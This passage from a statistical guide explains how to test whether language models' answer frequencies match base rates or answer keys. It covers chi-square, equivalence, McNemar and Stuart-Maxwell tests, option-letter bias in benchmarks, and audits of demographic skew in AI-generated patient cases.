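where m is Np rounded down and C(N, m + 1) is the number of ways to choose m + 1 answers from N. If a model names all fifty states equally often, each state's expected count in 200 calls is 4, and the actual count is off by 1.55 on average. Adding up the fifty differences gives 77.4. Dividing by 200 turns the counts into shares, and halving the result gives an average total variation distance of 0.19.

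So a tester who measures a distance of 0.19 in this case has found no evidence of a mismatch. By a normal approximation, a perfect sampler would exceed 0.23 about one time in twenty. The tester can also get both figures without formulas by recording the total variation distance in each simulation for the exact test. Berend and Kontorovich also prove that the floor can't exceed half the square root of K ÷ N for any reference, which is 0.25 for fifty states and 200 calls.

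For the five regions, the floor at 200 answers is about 0.05, far below the observed distance of 0.35. Subtracting the floor from the observed distance would overcorrect for chance. When the real differences are large, chance increases some of them and reduces others, so it adds much less to the total than it would for a perfect sampler.

The floor also limits the use of fixed thresholds. Jang and colleagues counted a model as failing if its distance from the target was above 0.20 after 200 calls. That worked for their lists of up to five options, where the floor is below 0.06. But with fifty states as the options, a perfect sampler would fail more than a third of the time.

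Some of their smaller distances could be due to chance. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a distance of 0.05 from a fair coin, which is a 55–45 split. Two hundred flips of a fair coin would be at least that uneven about one time in six.

Because the floor falls as the sample grows, a model tested 100 times will look worse than an identical model tested 1,000 times. The tester should use the same number of answers for both.

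### How many answers to collect

The right sample size depends on the length of the list, the smallest difference that matters and how much the tester cares about rare items.

| Calls | Noise floor, five regions | Noise floor, fifty equal states | Highest plausible share of an item that never came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.6% |
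| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06% |

Suppose the model answers North too often and the other regions proportionally less often. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the chi-square test needs about 70 answers if North's share is 20 percentage points too high, 290 if it is 10 points too high and 1,150 if it is 5 points too high. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed.

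Sun and colleagues suggest starting with about 200 simulated respondents, because in their tests a sample of 217 still matched the survey's election result, while a sample of 108 favoured the wrong candidate. This is a weak basis for a general rule, since the question had only two main answers and the margin of error at 217 respondents is still more than 6 points.

#### Items that never came up

An item that is missing from 100 answers may still have a true share of up to about 3%. At a share of 3%, the chance of it never appearing is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and at higher shares the chance is smaller. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers.

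So 100 calls that never produce "Kansas", which has 0.9% of US residents, don't show that the model avoids it.

Groups of items are easier to test. If a tester chooses twenty small states in advance and none of them appears in 100 answers, their combined share is probably below 3%. If all fifty states were equally likely, their share would be 40%.

### When the base rates are uncertain

When the base rates come from a survey or category norms, treating them as exact makes the mismatch look more certain than it is.

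The solution is a *test of homogeneity*, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Suppose the base rates for the regions came from a survey of 200 people, with 80 in the North, 50 in the South, and so on. For two samples of equal size, chi-square is the sum of (Oᵢ − Sᵢ)² ÷ (Oᵢ + Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is the survey count. Here it is 55.7, about half the original 105.8 but still far above the 5% cutoff of 9.49.

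If some counts are small, the tester can use a permutation test instead. The tester pools the model's answers with the survey's, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repeats, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the original statistic.

Collecting more answers from the model doesn't make the reference figure more precise. Sun and colleagues simulated the 2020 presidential vote ten times, with 5,441 simulated people each time. Only one of the ten samples differed significantly from the survey at the 5% level, but Joe Biden's share was below the survey figure in all ten, by an average of about 1.4 points. The survey's margin of error was about 1.5 points, so more simulated votes wouldn't show whether the gap was real.

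When published base rates come without sample sizes, the tester can repeat the analysis with the highest and lowest plausible figures for the main items. If the conclusion changes, the published rates aren't precise enough for the test.

### Showing that the answers match

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the model matches the reference, since the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. If a model named North 45% of the time instead of 40%, and named the other regions proportionally less often, a chi-square test with 200 answers would miss the difference more than four times in five.

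In Sun and colleagues' results for a question about income inequality, for example, the simulated answers for Native Americans didn't differ significantly from the real ones, but the answers for people who like to discuss politics did. Yet the match was worse for Native Americans by both distance measures, with a KL divergence of 0.011 compared with 0.003 and a total variation distance of 0.05 compared with 0.03. The larger difference wasn't significant because the survey included far fewer Native Americans.

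Showing a match requires an *equivalence test*, which reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is now that the distance between the model and the reference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the tester needs evidence to reject it. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko developed such a test in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023). Earlier tests required smooth distance measures, which rules out total variation distance because absolute values have a sharp corner at zero. Theirs works with it. They describe a version for two samples but note that it adapts easily to a known reference:

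1. Before collecting answers, choose the largest distance that would be acceptable, such as a total variation distance of 0.10.
2. Calculate the observed distance. If it is 0.10 or more, the test can't show a match.
3. Otherwise, find the distribution exactly 0.10 from the base rates that makes the observed counts most likely. This represents the most plausible model that is just bad enough to fail.
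4. Simulate many samples from that distribution, each with the same number of answers as the real one, and calculate each sample's distance from the base rates.
5. Conclude that the model is within the margin if the observed distance is smaller than 95% of the simulated ones.

Bastian and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so a total variation margin of 0.10 becomes 0.20 in their formulas. With large samples, their test is guaranteed to wrongly declare a match at most 5% of the time, and in some cases the error rate is lower.

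The margin should depend on how people will use the answers. If moving 10% of simulated survey respondents to other options could reverse the survey's conclusion, a margin of 0.10 is too large. The margin can instead apply to the largest difference for any single item, which suits a requirement such as "no region's share may be off by more than five points". A tester who sets the margin after seeing the results can make almost any model pass.

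Equivalence tests often need more answers than tests for a difference. For the five regions and a margin of 0.10, a rough calculation suggests that 200 answers would have to be within about 0.05 of the base rates to pass. The noise floor is also about 0.05, so even a perfect sampler would pass only about half the time. With 1,000 answers, the limit rises to about 0.075 and the noise floor falls to 0.02, so a perfect sampler would almost always pass.

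## Testing answers across many questions

When every question has its own right answer, the tester compares how often the model returns each item with how often that item is correct. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions whose right answers all come from four items, A to D. The model knows half of the answers for each item and answers A whenever it doesn't know.

| Right answer | Returned A | Returned B | Returned C | Returned D | Total |
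|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

The row totals show how often each answer appears in the answer key, and the column totals show how often the model gives it. The model scores 70%. Its only errors are 30 of its 50 guesses of A, and the other 20 happen to be right.

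Statisticians call the row and column totals the table's margins. A test of *marginal homogeneity* checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two sets of totals.

The total variation distance between the totals is 0.30, the same as the error rate, because every wrong answer is the same item. The distance can never be higher than the error rate, since each error moves one answer from one item to another, so a model that gets 95% of its answers right can have a distance of at most 0.05.

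### Why an ordinary chi-square is wrong here

The chi-square test for a single prompt assumes that every answer is an independent draw from one distribution. In a many-question task, each returned answer is paired with a correct one. If a model answers most questions correctly, its totals for each answer will be close to those in the answer key and will vary much less than random draws would. Because the chi-square test assumes the larger variation, it can miss a consistent bias.

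For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions with the same proportions in the key, and the model makes only 30 errors. It wrongly answers A to 15 questions whose correct answer is B, 10 whose answer is C and 5 whose answer is D, so it returns A 430 times instead of 400. The ordinary chi-square is 3.75 with 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.29), which is not unusual, even though all 30 errors were the same item.

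The ordinary test can also exaggerate a mismatch, because it treats the key's totals as exact, even though another set of questions would have slightly different totals. If a model's answers were unrelated to the questions but followed the same base rates, chi-square would average about twice what it should. The two-sample test of homogeneity allows for chance in the key but still ignores the pairing. For the 100 questions, the ordinary test gives a chi-square of 37.5 and the two-sample test gives 18.2, while the correct figure is 30.

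### McNemar's test for one item

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the totals for a single item. Lecture notes from the University of South Carolina illustrate it with a survey that asked the same people twice whether they approved of something. Of those who changed their minds, 150 went from approval to disapproval and 86 from disapproval to approval. The test leaves out the 1,364 people who gave the same answer twice, because their answers provide no evidence about the direction of change.

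For item A, the tester counts two kinds of error:

- b = the number of times the model returned A when the right answer was something else (30)
- c = the number of times the right answer was A but the model returned something else (0)

If the model tends to return A as often as A is correct, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), with 1 degree of freedom. Here it is 30, far above the 5% cutoff of 3.84.

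When b + c is below about 25, it's safer to calculate the exact probability that b + c fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

| Item | Returned when wrong (b) | Missed when right (c) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
| B | 0 | 15 | 0.00006 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0.06 |

With a Bonferroni correction for four tests, the significance threshold is 0.0125. The result for D isn't significant, even though the model missed half of the questions about it. No split of five or fewer errors can reach the 5% level, so rare items need more questions.

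### The Stuart-Maxwell test for all items

The Stuart-Maxwell test extends McNemar's to any number of items. Sun and Yang (2008), in *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, give the formulas:

1. **Find the differences.** For every item except one, subtract the number of times it was correct from the number of times the model returned it. Leaving out A, the differences are −15 for B, −10 for C and −5 for D. The choice of which item to leave out doesn't affect the result.
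2. **Build a table of variances.** The diagonal entry for an item is the number of errors that involve it, whether as the right answer or the returned one. Here these are 15, 10 and 5. The entry for a pair of items is minus the number of times the model confused them, in either direction. Here these are all 0, because the model never confused B, C and D with each other.
3. **Combine them.** If d is the list of differences and V is the table, the statistic is dᵀV⁻¹d.
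4. **Compare with chi-square.** The degrees of freedom are the number of items minus one.

When the pair entries are all 0, the statistic is just the sum of each difference squared and divided by its variance:

15² ÷ 15 + 10² ÷ 10 + 5² ÷ 5 = 30.

With 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0000014. The test on 1,000 questions gives the same result, because the 30 errors are the same and correct answers don't affect the statistic.

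Sun and Yang prefer a similar test, Bhapkar's, because it is better at detecting real differences. Its statistic is S ÷ (1 − S ÷ n), where S is the Stuart-Maxwell statistic and n is the number of questions. For the 100 questions, that is 30 ÷ 0.7 = 42.9. But Bhapkar's test tends to reject the null hypothesis too often. The two tests agree closely when there are many questions, so for the 1,000 questions Bhapkar's statistic is only 30.9.

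Software for both tests is free. Signorell documents an R function in *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test*, and the Python equivalent is statsmodels' *SquareTable.homogeneity*. If the model's errors never involve a particular item, the table V can't be inverted, and Signorell advises leaving that item out.

Signorell's page describes the null hypothesis as symmetry, meaning that the model returns B for A as often as it returns A for B. Marginal homogeneity is a weaker condition. If a model returned B for A, C for B and A for C ten times each, its errors wouldn't be symmetric, but its totals would match the key and the statistic would be 0. The statistic is also 0 for a model that always swaps Ohio and Texas, as long as each is the right answer equally often. The report should therefore always give accuracy beside the test.

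#### Long lists

With fifty US states, most states will be involved in only a few errors, and the chi-square approximation may be poor. Simulation is an alternative:

1. Calculate a statistic for the real data, such as the total variation distance between the answers and the key.
2. For each question, flip a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the right answer with the returned one.
3. Recalculate the statistic, repeat the swapping 9,999 times, and work out the p-value as in the simulated exact test for one prompt.

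Swapping changes nothing on questions the model got right, so this method also relies only on the errors. It is exact if the errors are symmetric. Otherwise, it is a good approximation when there are many errors.

A tester can also compare two models on the same questions by using the second model's answers as the key. *A New Statistical Approach for Comparing Algorithms for Lexicon Based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) describes using the Stuart-Maxwell test this way, to compare how often two programs gave texts each label.

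### Resampling by question

A p-value doesn't show how precisely the tester has measured the mismatch. The *bootstrap* gives a margin of error by treating the questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each question's right answer and returned answer together.
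3. Calculate each item's share of the answers minus its share of the key.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For A, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 39. Treating the answers and the key as two separate samples would give a wider interval of about 17 to 43.

If the tester asks each question ten times, all ten answers must stay together when the question is drawn. Otherwise a model that repeats itself exactly would seem to provide 1,000 independent results, and the Stuart-Maxwell statistic would rise from 30 to 300 without any new evidence. *Testing marginal homogeneity in clustered matched-pair data* (Yang, Sun and Hardin, 2011) adapts the formal test to such grouped data. Questions about the same document or family also form groups, and the tester should draw each group whole.

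### When overusing one item is the best policy

The example model answers A far too often, but this is the best strategy for its score. On the 50 questions where it has to guess, the correct answer is A for 20, B for 15, C for 10 and D for 5. The table compares four ways of guessing on these questions.

| When it doesn't know, the model | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 70% |
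| Guesses in proportion to the base rates | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 65% |
| Guesses evenly | 32.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 62.5% |
| Always answers D | 20 | 15 | 10 | 55 | 55% |

Guessing in proportion to the base rates matches the key's totals on average, but it is ten percentage points less accurate than always guessing A. A proportional guess is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, the collision probability of the base rates. Always guessing A is right with probability 0.40, their modal share. No other way of guessing can do better, because the chance of a correct guess is always a weighted average of the four base rates.

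So a mismatch alone doesn't show that the model is making an avoidable mistake. The first and last rows of the table both fail a test of marginal homogeneity, but one model has the highest score and the other the lowest.

The best policy also depends on the use. In a quiz, 70% is better than 65%. But if someone uses the model to fill in missing birthplaces and then counts how many people come from each state, always answering A would inflate A's count by three-quarters. Guessing each state in proportion to its share would get more individual birthplaces wrong but produce a better count.

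The scoring rule also affects whether a model should guess. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about the regions of France, lets models answer "Je ne sais pas" ("I don't know") but counts it as incorrect, so a guess can never lower the score. If a test deducts points for wrong answers, it may be better for the model to decline.

A is the best guess only if it is the most common right answer among the questions the model can't answer from recall. The most common answer in the full key can be different. If the model recalled nearly all of the answers that are A, most of the remaining questions would have other answers, and guessing A would lower its accuracy.

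### Looking at the wrong answers

A model's fallback answer, the one it gives when it fails to recall the correct one, is easier to see among the wrong answers than among all answers, because correct answers match the key whatever the fallback is. In the example, A makes up 70% of all answers but 100% of the wrong ones.

Comparing the wrong answers with the base rates would be a mistake, because A can't be a wrong answer to the 40 questions where it is right. Even for a proportional guesser, A would make up a smaller share of the errors than its base rate. An item with base rate p makes up a share of that guesser's errors proportional to p(1 − p), which in the example gives about 34% A, 30% B, 23% C and 13% D, instead of 40, 30, 20 and 10.

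A simpler method is to take only the questions where an item is wrong and calculate how often the model returned it. For A this is 30 of 60 questions, or 50%. For B it is 0 of 70, for C 0 of 80 and for D 0 of 90. These rates are easy to compare because each is divided by the number of questions where the model could have returned that item wrongly.

The full table of correct answers against returned answers also helps to separate a fallback from a confusion. If a model returns New York for people born in many different states, the errors are spread down the New York column, which suggests a fallback. Errors concentrated in one cell, such as Kansas returned only for people born in Missouri, also raise an item's total, but they probably come from confusing neighbouring states or the two Kansas Cities.

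### Using a balanced set of questions

A tester can remove the advantage of guessing the most common item by choosing questions so that each item is correct equally often. Suppose the same model gets 80 questions, 20 for each item. It knows the answers to 10 questions per item and answers A to the other 40, so it returns A 50 times and each other item 10 times. It scores 62.5%. A model that knew the same 40 answers but guessed the rest evenly, proportionally or always as D would get the same score on average. The overuse of A still shows in the answer counts, but it no longer raises the score.

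A tester can easily balance answer letters by rearranging the options, but balancing US states requires finding new questions. To include as many people born in Wyoming as in California, the tester may have to use less famous people from Wyoming, whom the model is less likely to know. Accuracy on a balanced set also doesn't predict accuracy on real questions, where the base rates are uneven.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests models by having them compare two entities, such as the populations of two cities. The researchers balanced the questions across several cues, including which entity was more popular and which came first. They warn that this protects only against the cues they measured.

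#### Common words in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found an early case of overused answers in OpenAI's GPT-3. In one test, DBPedia, the model sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics whose names are more common in Google's word counts (a correlation of 0.67), which Zhao and colleagues called *common token bias*. The correlation is imprecise because there were only 14 topics, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

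The same tendency appeared in factual recall. LAMA is a set of incomplete statements such as "Obama was born in", and GPT-3 often completed them with a common name like "America" when the right answer was rarer.

Examples in the prompt had a separate effect on the answers. When the researchers put four solved LAMA examples before each question, a small version of GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time. Testers who include examples should therefore vary them between questions, or the results may reflect the examples more than the model.

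To correct the bias, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave the model a content-free input, such as "N/A". In one prompt that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then divided each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input, so that every answer would score the same on that input. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

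An even split is a sensible target for DBPedia, where the topics are equally common, but less sensible for "N/A was born in", a prompt used for LAMA. Someone who knows nothing about a person should still think they are more likely to have been born in a populous country than a tiny one, and forcing an even split discards that information.

#### The same answers without a subject

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested whether models such as Google's BERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence, were recalling facts or guessing from the wording. They built a question set, WIKI-UNI, in which the right answers are spread nearly evenly. The five most common right answers covered 7.78% of the questions, but the model's five most common predictions covered 52.18%.

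Precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, so part of the LAMA score probably came from guessing common answers. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because a balanced set contains more questions with rare answers, and the models may have known less about those.

A second experiment avoids this problem. When the researchers hid the subject of each sentence, the models' predictions were distributed much as before, so the sentence template alone, such as "was born in", produced the usual answers. A tester can find a current model's default answer in the same way, by asking the question about an invented person. If the model mostly answers "New York", and "New York" is also the most overused answer in the real test, the overuse probably comes from that default. Some models may decline to answer about an invented person, so the test works best when the prompt asks for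 a guess.

### The letter A in multiple-choice tests

In multiple-choice tests, the closed set is the option letters, and a model can prefer one letter for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the subject. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured this preference on MMLU, a test with about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. To find each model's default letter, they gave it a question with no content, whose four options were all the word "choice", and put the letters in all 24 possible orders. All five models preferred A.

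The weakest model, GPT-2, answered A to almost everything, so its accuracy matched A's average share of the answer key across subjects, 23.1%. The shares for B, C and D are 24.5%, 25.4% and 27.0%, so A is the worst letter to fall back on. Unlike the example model, GPT-2 overused an item for no benefit.

They then made four versions of MMLU, each with the right answers moved away from one letter. When A was never correct, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.3%, compared with 44.5% to 51.2% on the other three versions. Llama 3's scores varied much less, from 56.0% to 62.9%.

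Moore and colleagues propose the lowest of the four scores as a measure of knowledge without guessing. It excludes guessing only for models that always guess the same letter. A model that knows half the answers and otherwise says A would score 50% on the version where A is never correct. A model with the same knowledge that guesses evenly would score about 62.5% on all four versions. The lowest score therefore still depends on how a model guesses, although it no longer rises when a model's default letter happens to be correct often.

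#### Rotating the options

A stronger design uses each question as its own control. The tester asks every question several times and moves each option through every position, so that each letter is correct equally often. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) used this design with 41 open-weight models on 12 tests.

If a model always chooses the same option text, its answers land once on each letter, and they can't make the letter totals uneven. Only questions where its choice changes can do that. Ok and colleagues use this fact to split the unevenness of the letter totals into two parts:

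standard deviation of the letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

The *flip rate* is the fraction of questions where the chosen option changes with the order. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions alone.

Two models can have the same totals for different reasons. Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions and answers A 55% of the time on them, while another flips on 60% and answers A 35% of the time on them. If both models spread their other answers to those questions evenly over B, C and D, and their answers to the remaining questions evenly over all four options, both choose A 31% of the time overall. The first model has a stronger preference for A, but it affects fewer questions.

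More accurate models flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the flip rate. Flips were also more common when the model's top two options had similar probabilities. Both results fit the idea that letters matter mainly when a model is unsure. However, the main results come from first-token probabilities, and many current models write out reasoning before they choose.

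When Ok and colleagues divided out each model's preference for particular letters, the skew fell, but the answers flipped almost as often. Combining the probabilities from one order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips. On some of those questions the models settled on a wrong answer, so a lower flip rate doesn't always mean better answers.

#### Current models

*CARTE* measures letter bias as the share of answers that would have to change letters for the model's letter frequencies to match the key's (the total variation distance). Among the 32 open-weight models tested, the bias was large mainly in weak models and base models. The base version of Google's small Gemma-4-E2B favoured A, but the bias shrank when the prompt included solved examples. One example also raised its accuracy on easy questions from 79.8% to 92.7%, so some of its errors probably came from the format rather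 than missing knowledge.

The strongest models have little room for letter bias on this test. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 95.2% on the 3,132 questions, so bias could have put at most about 5% of its answers on the wrong letter. For GLM-5.3, which averaged 85.4%, the limit is about 15%. Gemini's score may be slightly inflated, since an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions. These limits are based only on accuracy, and the real bias could be much smaller. Harder questions leave more room for bias, so they are a better place to look for a default letter.

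High accuracy also makes the ordinary chi-square test especially unsuitable. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a plan to shuffle the options on a law school admission test and compare the letters that models choose with an even split. If a model gets every question right, its letters match the key, so the test only shows whether the shuffling happened to spread the correct answers evenly across the letters. The paper also uses McNemar's test to compare accuracy on the same questions before and after shuffling, which is more informative.

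### Popular wrong options

Rotating the options reveals a preference for certain letters but not a preference for well-known names, because a model that always chooses the most famous person will choose that person in every position.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this by changing the wrong options while keeping the question and the right answer the same. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. The accuracy on different versions of the same 874 questions is better evidence than their headline result, that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the hardest version. Every wrong option in that version is more popular than the right one, so any error counts as choosing a more popular option.

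| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The small models did no worse against popular options than against random ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with little connection to the question can be easier to rule out than a plausible obscure one. Claude and Gemini scored six to eight points lower against popular options. Both are 2025 models, so newer ones may behave differently.

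The results for the larger models are less certain because two of the figures for Claude conflict. In the version with popular wrong options, the right answer is always the least popular of the four. The paper reports that Claude chose it 58.7% of the time, but also that Claude chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time. These choices can't overlap, yet the figures add up to 109.2%, so at least one must be wrong or follow a different definition.

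If the accuracies are correct, chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. Claude answered about 56 fewer questions correctly when the wrong options were popular. McNemar's test uses the number of questions that changed from right to wrong and the number that changed from wrong to right, which the paper doesn't report. With these scores, at most 666 questions could have changed, which would make the statistic 56² ÷ 666 = 4.7, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84. With fewer changes, the statistic would be higher.

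## Audits against population figures

Several research teams have run large one-prompt tests on medical questions, where real figures are available. They usually ask a model to describe a patient with a named disease, including the patient's race and gender. They then compare how often each race and gender appears across many descriptions with its share among real patients.

### Where the method comes from

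Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, introduced the design that most later audits copy. They chose 18 diagnoses, some about equally common in all groups and others, such as the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, more common in certain groups. For each diagnosis, they sent GPT-4 ten differently worded prompts 100 times each, because they calculated that 1,000 cases would give at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points. They took each group's real share of patients from a search of the medical literature on US patients.

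They ran chi-square tests and adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results. The racial mix of the patients differed significantly from the US figures for all 18 diagnoses, and the gender mix differed for all but prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, which each affect only one sex. Of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 described with sarcoidosis, 966 were Black, including 810 Black women. Both groups have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which are about equally common in men and women, it described men much more often than women.

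### 36,000 patients from two reasoning models

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Docking, Li and colleagues repeated the test on OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used the same 18 conditions and US figures, again with ten prompts, each run 100 times. The prompts specified a US population.

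Docking and colleagues report gaps in percentage points but write them with a percent sign. They subtract the real share from the model's share, so a model share of 60% and a real share of 40% give a gap of "+20%". If 20% of real patients with a disease were Black, a gap of "+44%" would mean that 64% of the model's patients were Black, rather than the 29% that a relative increase of 44% would give.

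| Race | o3-mini, median gap in points (range) | DeepSeek-R1, median gap in points (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |

Each figure is a median over the 18 conditions, so the columns don't add up to zero. The medians also depend on the choice of conditions. Zack and colleagues chose conditions partly for their real or perceived links with particular groups, so a list of everyday complaints might give quite different medians.

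The chi-square test rejected a match on race in all 18 conditions for both models. At least one race was off from the US figure by more than 20 percentage points in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. These large gaps are stronger evidence than the chi-square results because the US figures aren't exact. If a group's true share were 50% and the published figure were 45%, a perfect sampler would usually fail the chi-square test with 1,000 answers but stay well within the 20-point limit. Chance can't explain gaps that large, since sampling noise alone produces a total variation distance of only about 0.02 with five categories and 1,000 answers.

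Women were under-represented by a median of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1.

GPT-4 had failed to stay within the 20-point limit for race in 12 of the 18 conditions, with a median gap of +15 points for Black patients. Docking and colleagues conclude that better reasoning hadn't improved representation, and their results support this. There is less evidence that reasoning made representation worse, because they took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper instead of running that model again with their own prompts, and the models differ in many ways besides whether they reason.

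### Men with heart disease

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, used the same design for 15 heart and circulatory conditions. They collected 15,000 cases each from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They took the real shares from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the National Inpatient Sample, a database of hospital stays.

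When GPT-4 described 1,000 patients with heart failure, 901 of them were men, compared with about half of real patients. It described men too often in 14 of the 15 conditions tested, by an average of 30 percentage points.

GPT-4o did somewhat better. It described men too often in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women too often in the other four, by an average of 17. Because these errors partly cancel, the signed average of the 15 gaps is only about 9 points, half the typical error of about 18. Some conditions were still far off. Men made up 927 of the 1,000 heart-attack patients it described, compared with about 61% of real patients.

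The published p-values seem to have been calculated as if the national figures were less precise than they are. The p-value for heart failure is below 10⁻⁸⁴, which is about what a two-sample test gives if the real share came from a sample of only 1,000 people. A goodness-of-fit test would give about 10⁻¹⁴¹. The choice of test doesn't change the conclusion for a gap of 40 points, but it could for a small one. If a model described men in 54% of 1,000 cases and the true share were 50%, the p-value would be about 0.01 with a goodness-of-fit test and 0.07 with the two-sample test.

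### What a typical patient should represent

Krieger and colleagues begin one prompt with "Compose a brief presentation of a patient presenting with", followed by the name of the condition. Like "Name a tree", this leaves open whether the answer should be typical or randomly chosen. A model that always described the most common kind of patient would fail all these tests. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that models may default to "prototypical cases rather than representative samples".

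The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Both reasoning models tended to exaggerate whichever gender was more common, as a model that always picked the most common patient would. But men make up about 49% of US patients with hypertension, and GPT-4 described men in 878 of 1,000 cases. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a clearer exception in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which compared three Chinese models with national surveys. Men made up 79% of the hypertension patients that Baidu's Ernie described, but 42% of real ones. A model that always picked the most common patient would have described women in both cases.

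Models may instead be choosing the group with the highest risk. When Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases, they found that it justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in" and never cited figures. Twenty cases are too few to show how often models choose this way, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory. The group with the highest risk can also be a minority of patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else. That group would account for only about 31% of patients, so a model that always chose it would be wrong about both the typical patient and the overall mix.

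People also disagree about what teaching cases should show. Zack and colleagues want them to reflect who gets each disease, because students who see sarcoidosis only in Black women may overestimate Black women's risk and underestimate everyone else's. Lee, Gilliland and colleagues (2022), in *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes*, studied cases written by people at two US medical schools. They note that mentioning race without context can reinforce assumptions, while leaving it out can encourage students to ignore race.

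An exact sample of real patients is not always the best teaching set. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) points out that random sampling can miss rare but critical conditions while including many similar common cases. It also notes that researchers have rarely checked whether case sets drawn from real patients match the population. Without that comparison, the audits can't show whether models do worse than the teaching materials they might replace.

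The disagreement matters less for large sets than for single cases. A Black woman is a good choice for one sarcoidosis case. But if a medical school generates 1,000 cases and gets 966 Black patients, the mix is neither realistic nor deliberately varied.

### Is the national figure the right one?

*Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, 2025) compared simulated UK patients with the census for England and Wales. The researchers asked two older OpenAI models to play 250 patients each. The model the paper calls GPT-4-mini played men 92.8% of the time and used only nine combinations of first and last name.

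The census counts residents, not patients, and includes children under five, who make up 5.4% of the population but could hardly answer a medical student's questions. Figures for people who visit a doctor would be more suitable, but they probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because neither model produced anyone older than 56, and almost any realistic group of patients would include many older people.

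*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) shows how to check a reference more thoroughly. Keough gave four models descriptions of people from 120 demographic groups and asked how those people would answer mental-health questionnaires, including one that scores depression from 0 to 24. This produced 28,800 simulated assessments. For every group with a usable benchmark in a national US health survey, the models' average depression score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high.

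Depression rates had risen since the main benchmark's survey years, 2005 to 2018, so Keough recalculated the benchmarks with data from 2021 to 2023. The average adult score in the newer data was 3.97, up from 2.98. Part of that rise may have occurred because people had begun to enter their own answers instead of giving them to an interviewer. With the new benchmarks, the gaps shrank by about one point, but none disappeared.

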